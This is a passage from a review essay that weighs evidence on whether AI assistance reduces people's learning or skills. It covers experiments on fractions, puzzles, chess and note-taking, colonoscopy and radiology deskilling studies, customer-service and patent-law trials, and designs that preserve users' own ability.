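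Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler kind of help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* and found something in between. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. In the middle phase, some could press a button labelled as AI help, which gave the correct position of one object for a penalty of a fraction of a point. The penalty was smaller for some people than for others. Once the button was gone, all the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered help at the smaller penalty took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had the button.

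Wu and colleagues emphasise that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who did not. As in the fractions experiment, though, people chose whether to ask. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, but it gives weaker evidence that help reduces learning. Between the first and last phases, people with cheap help improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute and people with none by 1.95. People with cheap help may have improved less at the puzzles, but the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

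### What people do with the time they save

Contractor and Reyes gave all their students the same 35 minutes, and most used nearly all of it. Students who finished part of the essay quickly could spend the spare time reading. At home, a student whose AI finishes the assignment in five minutes may stop working. An experiment with fixed time can therefore show a gain from a tool that lowers learning in ordinary use.

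Some evidence suggests that people learn less when generative AI does the work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of secondary-school students in China by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI scored just as well. However, students were not assigned to work quickly or slowly, so those who rushed might have learned less even without AI.

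*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks for the same effect over a longer period by comparing mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with those it can't. After the release of ChatGPT, students taking later tests without supervision became more likely to get the AI-solvable problems right than the others, with the odds of a correct answer rising by a cumulative 85 per cent. On supervised tests, the trend went the other way by a comparable amount.

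The simplest explanation is that students used AI on the unsupervised tests and had learned less from problems it could do for them. A general decline in teaching or effort after the pandemic would not obviously affect the two kinds of problem differently, or reverse when a supervisor was present. This evidence is indirect, because nobody assigned students to use AI, but it covers years of ordinary study, unlike the experiments.

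### Why people do worse without the AI

In the experiments that found a loss, the control group practised and many people in the AI group did not. If practice works, the control group should score higher later, even if using AI has no harmful effect on the mind. The same gap might have appeared if a friend had supplied the answers.

An experiment could test this by adding a group that neither practises nor uses AI, and who might watch a film while the others work on fractions. If the AI users later do as well as the film group, their session taught them nothing but did not make them worse. If they do worse than the film group, using the AI harmed them in some way beyond the missed practice. None of the experiments that found a loss after removing the AI had such a group.

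Liu and colleagues think that the AI does have an additional harmful effect. They propose that people who have seen it finish problems in seconds get frustrated by their own speed, so the same work feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both ideas would explain why people skip more problems, but the experiments did not measure how hard the work felt or what people believed about their ability.

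A simpler possibility is that people reacted to losing something useful. Riva and colleagues point out that if researchers test people immediately after removing the AI, a drop in performance may reflect motivation or the need to adapt to the new conditions. Someone who has had answers on request for ten minutes, and gets no reward for solving the next three problems alone, has little reason to try. The control group in the second fractions experiment had a similar change of screen when its sidebar disappeared, but losing three worked examples is much less disappointing than losing an assistant that can supply every answer.

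These explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is surprise or annoyance, the gap should close after a few problems, or by the next day. If the cause is low motivation, paying people for correct answers should shrink it. If people have missed out on practice, neither time nor money will help much, but they should catch up once they have done that practice. Researchers could check by testing both groups again after each had spent an hour working alone.

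On present evidence, missed practice best explains the results for the Turkish pupils, whose grades depended on the exam, and for the developers, who did worst on the skill that the AI had saved them from using. Reduced effort fits the reading experiment better. Both could have contributed to the results of the fractions experiments. Most adults learned fractions at school, so people in the control group were mainly refreshing an old skill, and the AI users might need only a few problems to do the same.

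Missing one practice session matters little if a student can make it up. A student who had AI do most of the assignments in a course would lose more, because each topic often depends on the one before. The experiments that removed the AI after a single session could not measure how such losses add up. The study of the proof course lasted longer and found no clear loss, but its students had only one period of early access, and the comparison ended when the others got the system too.

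## Do trained professionals lose skills when they use AI?

The experiments with pupils and software developers mostly concerned learning that people missed out on, rather than the loss of skills they already had. Some recent studies of doctors measured their performance before they began to use AI, which the studies of pilots and accountants did not do.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system is an image detector, not generative AI, and marks possible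 growths on the live video.

The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. After the AI system arrived, it was on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before its arrival with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

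Before the AI system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4 per cent). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means they found adenomas in about one fewer patient in every 17. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, but they were too rare for the study to detect a modest difference.

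Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, wrote that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". The study can't establish this because it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the system. Other changes between the autumn and the winter could have contributed to the decline.

### Other explanations for the fall

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. One is a change in the patients. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, age group and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the result barely changed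 (an odds ratio of 0.69, against 0.70 before). This partly answers the concern, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination.

Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the results. Busy doctors might withdraw the camera faster and miss more, but the study has no data on withdrawal times.

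The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors are unlikely to have kept the AI for their harder cases. If they had, the unassisted cases would be a misleading sample. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. That may be true of their skill, but their workload and patients could change within weeks.

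In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies done *with* AI, lower than the 28.4 per cent before the system arrived, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. This is also puzzling, because the rate should have gone up if the AI helped at all and nothing else had changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the fall on AI-free days is weaker evidence that the doctors lost skill. Or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully even when the AI was on. The study cannot separate these possibilities.

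Chance may also have played a part. The detection rate fell at all four centres, but most at the two where it had been highest, including a drop of 12 percentage points at a centre that started at 39.7 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Much of the overall fall also came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which was not a significant change.

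In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that doctors' performance had changed but proposed a less worrying reason. They suggested that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. Doctors might spend less effort scanning each frame for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. In their reply to this and other criticism, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said that researchers still had to determine whether the effect was real.

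Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Such doctors could still find adenomas as well as before if they made the effort. A loss of motivation or focus would be no better for patients than a loss of skill, but the remedy would be different. The doctors were also still using AI on other days, so the study does not show what happens once people give it up.

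### Later studies of doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills after using AI. The review omits at least three other studies, two of which tested doctors after they had stopped using AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. They counted doctors as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

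Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, studied three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. The radiologists stopped using the AI and reread 980 chest scans they had first reported before they had it. After three months without AI, they read the same scans again.

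| Group | Before AI | With AI | Unaided after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors (19), adenoma found | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norwegian experienced doctors (6), polyp found | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian inexperienced doctors (7), polyp found | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Radiologists (3), nodule reported | 37.8% | not measured | 26.5% at first, 43.2% three months later |

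Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. The odds ratio comparing their last phase with their first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the study makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The study also did not count polyps under five millimetres, which are the easiest to miss.

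Another reason the experienced Norwegians might have lost nothing is that they may have mostly ignored the AI, and so kept practising without its help. Their detection rate did not rise when they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the AI, but they were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

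In the radiology study, the radiologists read the same scans each time, so a change in patients cannot explain why they reported so many fewer nodules just after they stopped using the AI. The fall came mainly from nodules of five millimetres or less. But nobody established which nodules were real, so the radiologists may have missed real ones or stopped reporting harmless specks. Their first reading was also part of ordinary clinical work, while the later two were for research and used the images alone. People may take less care when no patient depends on the result, although that would not explain why the radiologists reported more nodules on the third reading than on the second.

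The three radiologists recovered after three months without the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may also fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors had mostly changed how they searched and could change back. This conclusion is still tentative, because the radiologist study had only three participants and no comparison group. Having seen the scans twice before may also have helped the radiologists on the third reading.

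A three-year study at one Japanese hospital found no decline either, although its doctors kept using AI throughout, as the Polish ones did. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 colonoscopies in rooms with AI and the same number in rooms without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. (It also describes the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced doctors, which is a mistake, since all 19 were highly experienced.)

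Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could mask a loss. The two groups of patients may also have differed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that AI might distract them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it. They thought AI was unlikely to matter for such large growths and attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. That is plausible, but it also weakens their own result. If the patients examined without AI had more disease, doctors could find growths in them more often without being any better at looking.

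### Customer service and patent law

Evidence on professionals who use *generative* AI is scarcer and more encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm that introduced an assistant to suggest replies during live chats. According to Riva and colleagues, agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained 30 per cent, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but slightly less well.

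The assistant sometimes broke down, so the researchers could see how agents worked without it. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that agents kept some of their gains during these outages. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the firm's best performers, whose conversations the assistant was trained on. A new agent who sends a suggested reply and sees the customer calm down may remember it for the next angry customer.

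During an outage, agents did better on average than before they had the assistant, which suggests that using it had not quickly made them dependent on it. But the agents who gained most had little skill to lose, so their results are evidence about learning rather than skill loss. The average is weaker evidence about the experienced agents, and an outage shows only how people cope for a short time. Tsipursky also regards the outage evidence as suggestive and notes that it comes from one kind of work at one firm.

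A trial by Autor and colleagues, described by Riva and colleagues, is more relevant to skill loss because it included senior professionals. The researchers randomly gave an AI drafting assistant to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. The assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' while they had access to it. Three months later, all the lawyers did a draft-markup task without AI. Those who had used the assistant did better, but the advantage was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no gain on average.

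So the most experienced people seem to have learned from the AI, whereas in the customer-service study it was mainly the newcomers who did. Perhaps a senior lawyer can tell why a suggested claim is good, while a junior accepts it without knowing why. The trial showed no sign that three months with generative AI weakened experienced lawyers' skills. But the final task was editing, so the trial doesn't show whether they got worse at writing a patent from scratch.

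### What the surveys measured

Articles often cite two surveys as proof that AI is making people worse at thinking. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

These answers describe how much effort people remember making on particular tasks. People may think less critically when they ask an AI to reformat a list than when they ask it for legal advice, because the list needs less thought, and they may also trust the AI more with the list. Such differences between tasks could produce the link between confidence and effort even if nobody had lost an ability. Nobody took a test of critical thinking, with or without AI, so the survey cannot show whether these workers could still think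 critically when they needed to.

Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more often had lower critical-thinking scores. The journal has since corrected the article. Riva and colleagues point out that the scores were self-reported and that each person was surveyed only once. A survey like this would find the same correlation if people who had always scored lower used AI more, even if nobody's score had changed.

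Gerlich also reported that cognitive offloading mediated the correlation, meaning that the link between AI use and critical thinking shrank once the analysis accounted for offloading. This would happen if AI use led people to offload and offloading weakened their thinking. It could also happen if people who already thought less critically offloaded more and therefore used AI more. The study measured all three at once, so it cannot show which came first.

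### What a convincing study would need

A convincing study would add a randomly chosen comparison group to the before-and-after design, and allow months of AI use before the final unaided test. The estimated effect is then

effect of AI = (after − before) with the tool − (after − before) without it

If detection fell from 28 to 22 per cent among doctors who used AI and from 28 to 25 per cent among those who did not, AI would account for three of the six percentage points. Something that affected both groups, such as busier clinics, would account for the other three.

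Such a study would need about 1,700 colonoscopies from each group in each period, or 6,800 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent caused by AI. The real number would be higher, because colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results. Researchers could need fewer if they also showed doctors recorded examinations in which experts had already identified every adenoma. All the doctors would then assess the same cases, and researchers could count false alarms as well as misses.

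The timing of the final test matters too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which, over several weeks, people became less accurate on new items tested straight after they used AI. The decline could reflect lower effort as well as lower skill. As with the pupils and other learners, a second, later test would help to distinguish the two. If doctors still missed more adenomas than the comparison group after a few months of unaided work, they would probably have lost some skill.

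## Which ways of using a tool preserve the user's own ability?

Few doctors, drivers or students will give up their tools to protect their skills, so it is more practical to ask whether they can keep more of their ability by using the same tools differently.

One proposed principle is that a tool weakens a memory or skill less when the user still performs the step that builds it. For example, someone who learns phone numbers by repeating them aloud could repeat a new number a few times before saving it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a similar distinction from education research. People seeking *instrumental* help ask for just enough to continue by themselves, while people seeking *executive* help want someone else to finish the problem or the next step.

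Some earlier results fit the principle. Henkel's students remembered details normally when they zoomed in on part of an object, and neither the pupils with the guided tutor nor the adults who asked for hints did clearly worse than people without AI. But the principle is only useful if researchers can name the important step in advance, because they could make it fit any result by choosing the step afterwards.

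### Taking notes as well as photos

A student can photograph a lecture slide and get a complete copy without understanding any of it. Taking notes also produces an external record, but the student has to decide what to write down and usually how to word it.

In *Snap & Write*, Trego, Soares and Ditta tested both methods. Each student watched two five-minute recorded lectures, one on cheesemaking and one on printmaking. An icon showed which half of the slides to photograph, and during one lecture the students also took notes by hand. After a five-minute game, they filled in missing words in sentences from the lectures, without looking at their notes or photos. The table shows their results on questions about text from the slides.

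| Experiment | Students | Slide not photographed | Slide photographed | Lecture without notes | Lecture with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | 46 | 29% | 19% | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 2. Laboratory | 216 | 23% | 20% | 19% | 26% |
| 3. Online | 192 | 26% | 31% | 24% | 32% |

(For the second experiment, the paper prints the same two photo averages for these questions as for all questions together, so one pair may be a mistake.)

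Notes improved memory in the two larger experiments, while photos harmed it in both laboratory experiments. In the first experiment, photos did harm only in the lecture where students were also taking notes, as if the two tasks competed. In the second, much larger experiment, photos did about the same harm with or without notes. Taking notes therefore seems to help students remember a lecture, but it doesn't cancel the harm from photos. Photos may also make the notes slightly worse. In the second experiment, students' notes contained 20 per cent of the tested answers for slides they had not photographed and 16 per cent for slides they had.

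In the online experiment, taking photos raised scores for text on the photographed slides, but not for things the lecturer only said. Trego and colleagues suggest that people watching at home are more distracted, and that taking a photo brings their attention back to the slide. But some students may have looked at their photos during the test, which would produce the same pattern. Nobody supervised them, and the researchers excluded 90 of the 342 participants for using their notes or photos. Others may have done the same without admitting it. Cheating could also explain the benefit of notes online, but not in the laboratory, where a researcher took the notebook away before the test.

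The laboratory results fit the principle, because note-takers have to process the lecture to make their record. But the results don't show which part of note-taking helps. Students in the second experiment also reported less mind-wandering when they took notes, so note-taking may have helped simply by keeping them listening.

### Looking at the photos afterwards

People usually photograph slides to look at later, but the studies above did not let participants review their photos. In *Snap & Write* (Wong and Lim, 2023), some students took notes by hand, some photographed every slide, and some did neither. The photographers could review their photos before the test, but they remembered no more than the students who had done neither, and less than the note-takers. The test came soon after the lecture, however, and Trego and colleagues knew of no study in which students reviewed photos before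 a delayed test, as they would when revising for an exam.

A museum study in which photographers' recall fell least is not evidence that photos help after a delay. *Capturing the Experience* (Say, Akbulut and Öztürk, 2025) reports on 60 students who observed, photographed or filmed 12 objects in a maritime museum in Mersin, Turkey. Over the next two weeks, recall scores fell by 40 per cent among the photographers, 79 per cent among the observers and 78 per cent among those who filmed. Say and colleagues suggest that the photos acted as cues, but the students had deleted their photos in front of the researchers after the first test, so they could not have used them. The photographers had also scored lower than the observers to begin with, which left them less to forget, and the students had chosen their own groups.

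The principle predicts that the way people review photos matters. Someone who tries to remember what was on a slide before opening the photo practises retrieving the information, while someone who only scrolls through their photos does not. None of these studies compared the two.

### Feedback and rewards during fraction practice

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people use an AI assistant without limiting what it could do. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. The assistant gave general guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer.

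The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI, and another had only the AI assistant. A third had the assistant and received feedback after each problem. This was a short AI-written message that described how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice on the next problem, but it did not tell them to ask for less help. A fourth group had the assistant and earned points, which had no monetary value, instead of receiving feedback. A correct answer earned ten points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The last group had the assistant, the feedback and the points.

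| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95 per cent interval 0.22 to 1.00). The share of people who asked at least once was similar with feedback (38 per cent) and with AI only (39 per cent), but those who received feedback were less likely to keep asking. After requesting one answer, they requested the next 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people without feedback. The reward did not significantly affect requests for full answers (odds ratio 0.66, 95 per cent interval 0.31 to 1.40), but it made people use the assistant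 less overall.

On the later test, the two groups with feedback solved about 65.5 per cent of the problems and the two AI groups without it about 60 per cent, a difference of a third of a problem out of six (odds ratio 1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). The two groups with the reward solved about 61 per cent and the two without it about 65 per cent, but this difference was not significant. So the reward led people to use the AI less without any sign that they learned more, possibly because it discouraged requests for guidance as well as for answers.

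The evidence for feedback is promising but modest. Maier and colleagues had planned one-tailed tests, and neither benefit would quite reach significance on a two-tailed test. People who practised with AI but no feedback did not do significantly worse than people who practised without AI, so there was little harm for feedback to prevent. People who received feedback scored about the same as those who practised without AI, and everyone took the test straight after practising.

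It is also unclear whether feedback helped *by* reducing requests for answers. Among people with AI, asking for the answer to an extra 10 per cent of the practice problems went with 32 per cent lower odds of solving a test problem. Feedback reduced these requests by only about five percentage points. Even if asking for answers caused the whole of that difference in test performance, a five-point reduction would multiply the odds of solving a test problem by only

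(1 / 0.68)^0.5 ≈ 1.21

The estimated effect of feedback was 1.51. The messages may have helped in some other way, perhaps by prompting people to think about what they had not understood, which could have helped even those who never used the assistant. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

### Asking later and asking for less

In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Of two otherwise average people, the one who worked alone for an extra minute during the 20-minute practice phase was later about 1.5 per cent more accurate and 2.5 per cent faster. How often people pressed the help button had no relation to how much they improved, once the analysis accounted for their initial ability.

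This fits the principle, but people decided for themselves when to ask, and those who waited may simply have been more persistent. The link was also weak, barely distinguishable from zero in the main analysis and indistinguishable from it once the analysis included the price of help.

The price was set at random, so it gives better evidence about cause. When each request cost 0.18 points instead of 0.1, people asked about half as often on average, though this difference was uncertain. After the button was removed, they took 87 seconds per puzzle, compared with 112 for people who had been offered the lower price, and were about as accurate. Raising the price slightly seems to have done some good, while the reward in the fraction experiment did not. One difference is that points in the puzzle experiment were worth real money. The button always gave the same kind of help, so the study can't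 show whether a hint would have been better than an answer.

A chess experiment comes closer to testing that. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an account by one of the researchers, describes how more than 200 students trained on an app for 12 weeks. Everyone received automatic tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for help at any time. This help revealed solutions, according to *Research platform overview*. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that students with the button improved by 30 per cent and those without it by 64 per cent.

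Students with the button probably improved less partly because they played less. They completed 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using the button made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing that much less would reduce a gain of 64 per cent to about 49 per cent, so something else would have to explain the rest of the drop to 30 per cent.

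Asking for help harmed learning most on problems that were difficult but within a student's reach. Help with very easy or very hard problems made little difference. The principle predicts this, because people learn little from doing what they can already do or attempting what is far beyond them. However, the students chose when to ask, so this finding is less secure than the comparison between the groups. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether students with the button learned less than they would have with no AI.

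The students knew they were relying on the button too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. This seems to conflict with the fraction experiment, where telling people how they were using the assistant did change their behaviour. The fraction messages were specific and came after every problem, which may have made them harder to ignore than a general awareness of relying too much. But that experiment lasted a single session, and people might stop reading such messages after a few weeks.

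In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, students in the proof course could use a chatbot or a feedback tool that required them to submit their own written proof first. Once everyone had access, every additional 100 chatbot messages were associated with a score about three points lower on the next exam, after adjustment for previous exam score and confidence. Use of the feedback tool was not associated with lower scores. Less confident students used both tools more, so confidence alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But students too lost to write a proof could only use the chatbot, so it may still have attracted those who were struggling most.

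*Beyond Access* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a statistics course. On one quiz taken without help, students given guided AI scored 16 points higher than those given unrestricted AI and 23 points higher than those given none. The analysis was exploratory and the estimates were very imprecise. The 16-point difference could plausibly be anything from zero to 33 points, and the differences on the final exam were not statistically significant.

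AI models may not leave much for the user to do unless someone designs them to. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had several models decide whether to step in as a student, played by a small language model, worked through a problem. On average, the models stepped in 90 per cent of the time, after seeing about a fifth of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded without help. When people played the teacher on a set of brain teasers, they waited longer and tended to give hints, while the models tended to give complete solutions. Because the student was not a person, the experiment is evidence about how AI models help, but not about how much people learn from them.

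### Where the principle fails

If working alone first is what matters, requiring it should help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested this requirement with 334 university students, who had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had an AI tutor throughout, another had to read alone for ten minutes before getting it, and a third had only the textbook. Everyone then took the same multiple-choice test without the book or the tutor.

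Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Students who read alone before getting the tutor scored 0.13 higher, which was not significant. The 0.21 difference between the two tutor groups just missed significance (*p* = .066). The result doesn't support the researchers' prediction that reading alone first would work better, but it doesn't firmly show that waiting did harm.

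Fischer and colleagues found that students who had to wait for the tutor sent a burst of long messages as soon as it appeared, while the others used it gradually as they read. The students who waited also had ten minutes less with it. Perhaps students benefited from connecting an explanation to a passage at the moment it became confusing, and the delay prevented that. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation made after seeing the results. It may matter more that the tutor could explain the textbook but could not take the test, so asking it questions did not let students avoid learning.

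The best time to get help may also depend on how long people have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with plenty of time did best on an essay when they got the AI only after working alone, while people under time pressure did best when they had it from the start. The essays were written with AI, so the results don't show what people could do without it later, but they suggest that a rule to try first will be hardest to follow when people are in a hurry.

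Students in Henkel's study, and later in Soares and Storm's, remembered less of what they photographed even when they also got a good, uninterrupted look at it, which normally builds a memory. So leaving people time for the important step is not enough if using the tool changes how well they do it. The principle works better for problem solving, where a researcher can see whether someone wrote the proof or found the chess move, than for attention, which is much harder to observe.

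### Which skills are worth keeping?

Practising everything a tool can do would use up much of the time it saves. Maier and colleagues point out that someone who wants an email drafted, a tax return filled in or some data sorted needs a complete answer. A person may reasonably let a skill go if the tool is reliable (which includes being available when needed), failure would do little harm, and the person doesn't need the skill to check the output. An email to a friend usually meets all three conditions. A tax return may not, since a mistake can be expensive and someone who knows nothing about tax may not notice it.

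A problem from the proof course shows how the conditions can give different answers for two parts of one task. A student wanted to know how many five-card hands contain exactly two Jacks. The standard method is to choose two of the four Jacks and then three of the other 48 cards:

6 × 17,296 = 103,776

The student had also tried choosing three different ranks for the other cards and then a suit for each:

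6 × 220 × 4³ = 84,480

This task requires multiplication and a counting argument. The student can reasonably leave the multiplication to a calculator, as long as the exam allows one. Calculators are reliable, a mistyped number in homework does little harm, and the student can check the result just by noticing that 6 × 17,000 is about 100,000.

The counting argument meets none of the conditions. The course chatbot, which used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, wrongly told the student that the second method counted some hands more than once. The method actually misses hands in which some of the other cards share a rank, such as two Jacks, two Kings and a five. A current model would probably get this right, but the students had no AI in the exam. A student who doesn't understand counting would lose marks there and may struggle with later topics. Students also need to understand counting to check what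 the chatbot says. Someone who does can see that the second method's answer, 84,480, is too small, so the method must be leaving hands out.

The answer may change if the student never uses combinatorics after the course, because failure then does little harm and there may be nothing to check. The third condition also matters less when people can check the output another way, for example by asking a colleague or using a second tool that is unlikely to make the same mistake.

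The harm from losing a tool depends partly on how much warning people get. Relearning is usually quick, so someone with a week's notice before an exam may be able to recover a skill they have let go. A pilot whose navigation display fails during a flight has no time to relearn and needs to have kept in practice. Someone who never learned the skill needs even more notice, so students have reason to be more careful than experienced workers about what they hand over to a tool.

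## How far do the older findings apply to generative AI?

Articles about AI sometimes cite photography research as evidence. In *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, a New Scientist feature mainly about ChatGPT and similar tools, Frankel (2025) mentions a 2018 study in which people remembered museum objects less well after photographing them. Frankel attributes this to people unconsciously relying on their phones to remember for them. The article then describes a spiral in which people who offload more use their brains less, and so offload even more.

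Both steps go beyond the evidence. People forget photographed paintings about equally whether they keep or delete the photos, which casts doubt on the explanation. Nobody has followed people long enough to observe the spiral. Even if both steps were right for cameras, they might not apply to chatbots.

### Five differences

| | Henkel's students | People using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What they hand over | A visual record of an object | Storage, but also explaining, planning, writing and reasoning |
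| How long they use the tool | One museum tour, with a test the next day | Possibly years, though most experiments last an hour or two |
| Whether they still have it | They had no photos during the test | Usually at work, but often not in an exam or an outage |
| How reliable it is | A photo shows what was in the frame | An answer can be wrong or invented, and can change with the model |
| Which loss researchers measured | Item forgetting | Mostly forgone learning, with a few studies of skill loss |

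Henkel's test resembles a closed-book exam more than ordinary office work, where people can go back to the tool. Chatbots are also less reliable than cameras, which could help or hurt memory. Someone who distrusts a chatbot has a good reason to remember the facts, which they don't have with a camera. But someone who trusts it may come to believe something false, whereas a photo still shows the right object even if the person has forgotten it.

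Henkel measured how well people remembered museum objects, so the size of her effect can't be used to predict how much algebra a pupil will fail to learn by copying answers (see the last row of the table).

### When the tool does the reasoning

The main argument that generative AI will do more harm than older tools is that people can hand over more of their thinking to it. Margondai and colleagues suggest that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can do the composing too. A visitor who photographs a vase may miss a chance to study it, but a student who has a chatbot write an essay about the vase also misses practice at choosing facts, putting them in order and noticing where they conflict. The student will need those skills for essays on other subjects, so the loss could affect those too. Margondai and colleagues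 regard this as a hypothesis with limited early support, "not an established mechanism".

Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants who lost their software, told Lenharo that generative AI is "the first technology that automates various cognitive faculties around thinking and interpretation". It covers a wider range of tasks than any earlier tool, but older tools also automated some reasoning. Satellite navigation chooses a route, and the software in his study applied accounting rules. The research on drivers, pilots and accountants is therefore a closer precedent for AI than the camera study, although weaker evidence of cause and effect.

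*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) makes a related argument, that chatbots collapse the intermediate steps of finding and using knowledge into a single response. Someone who searches the web has to choose between pages and reconcile what they find. In an experiment Frankel describes, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun asked 1,100 volunteers to research how to plant a vegetable garden, using either a web search or ChatGPT, and then write a short essay of advice. The ChatGPT users tended to write shorter essays with fewer facts, which Melumad and Yun took as a sign that they had learned more passively and understood less. That may be right, but the ChatGPT users may have come across fewer facts, and essay length is only an indirect measure of understanding.

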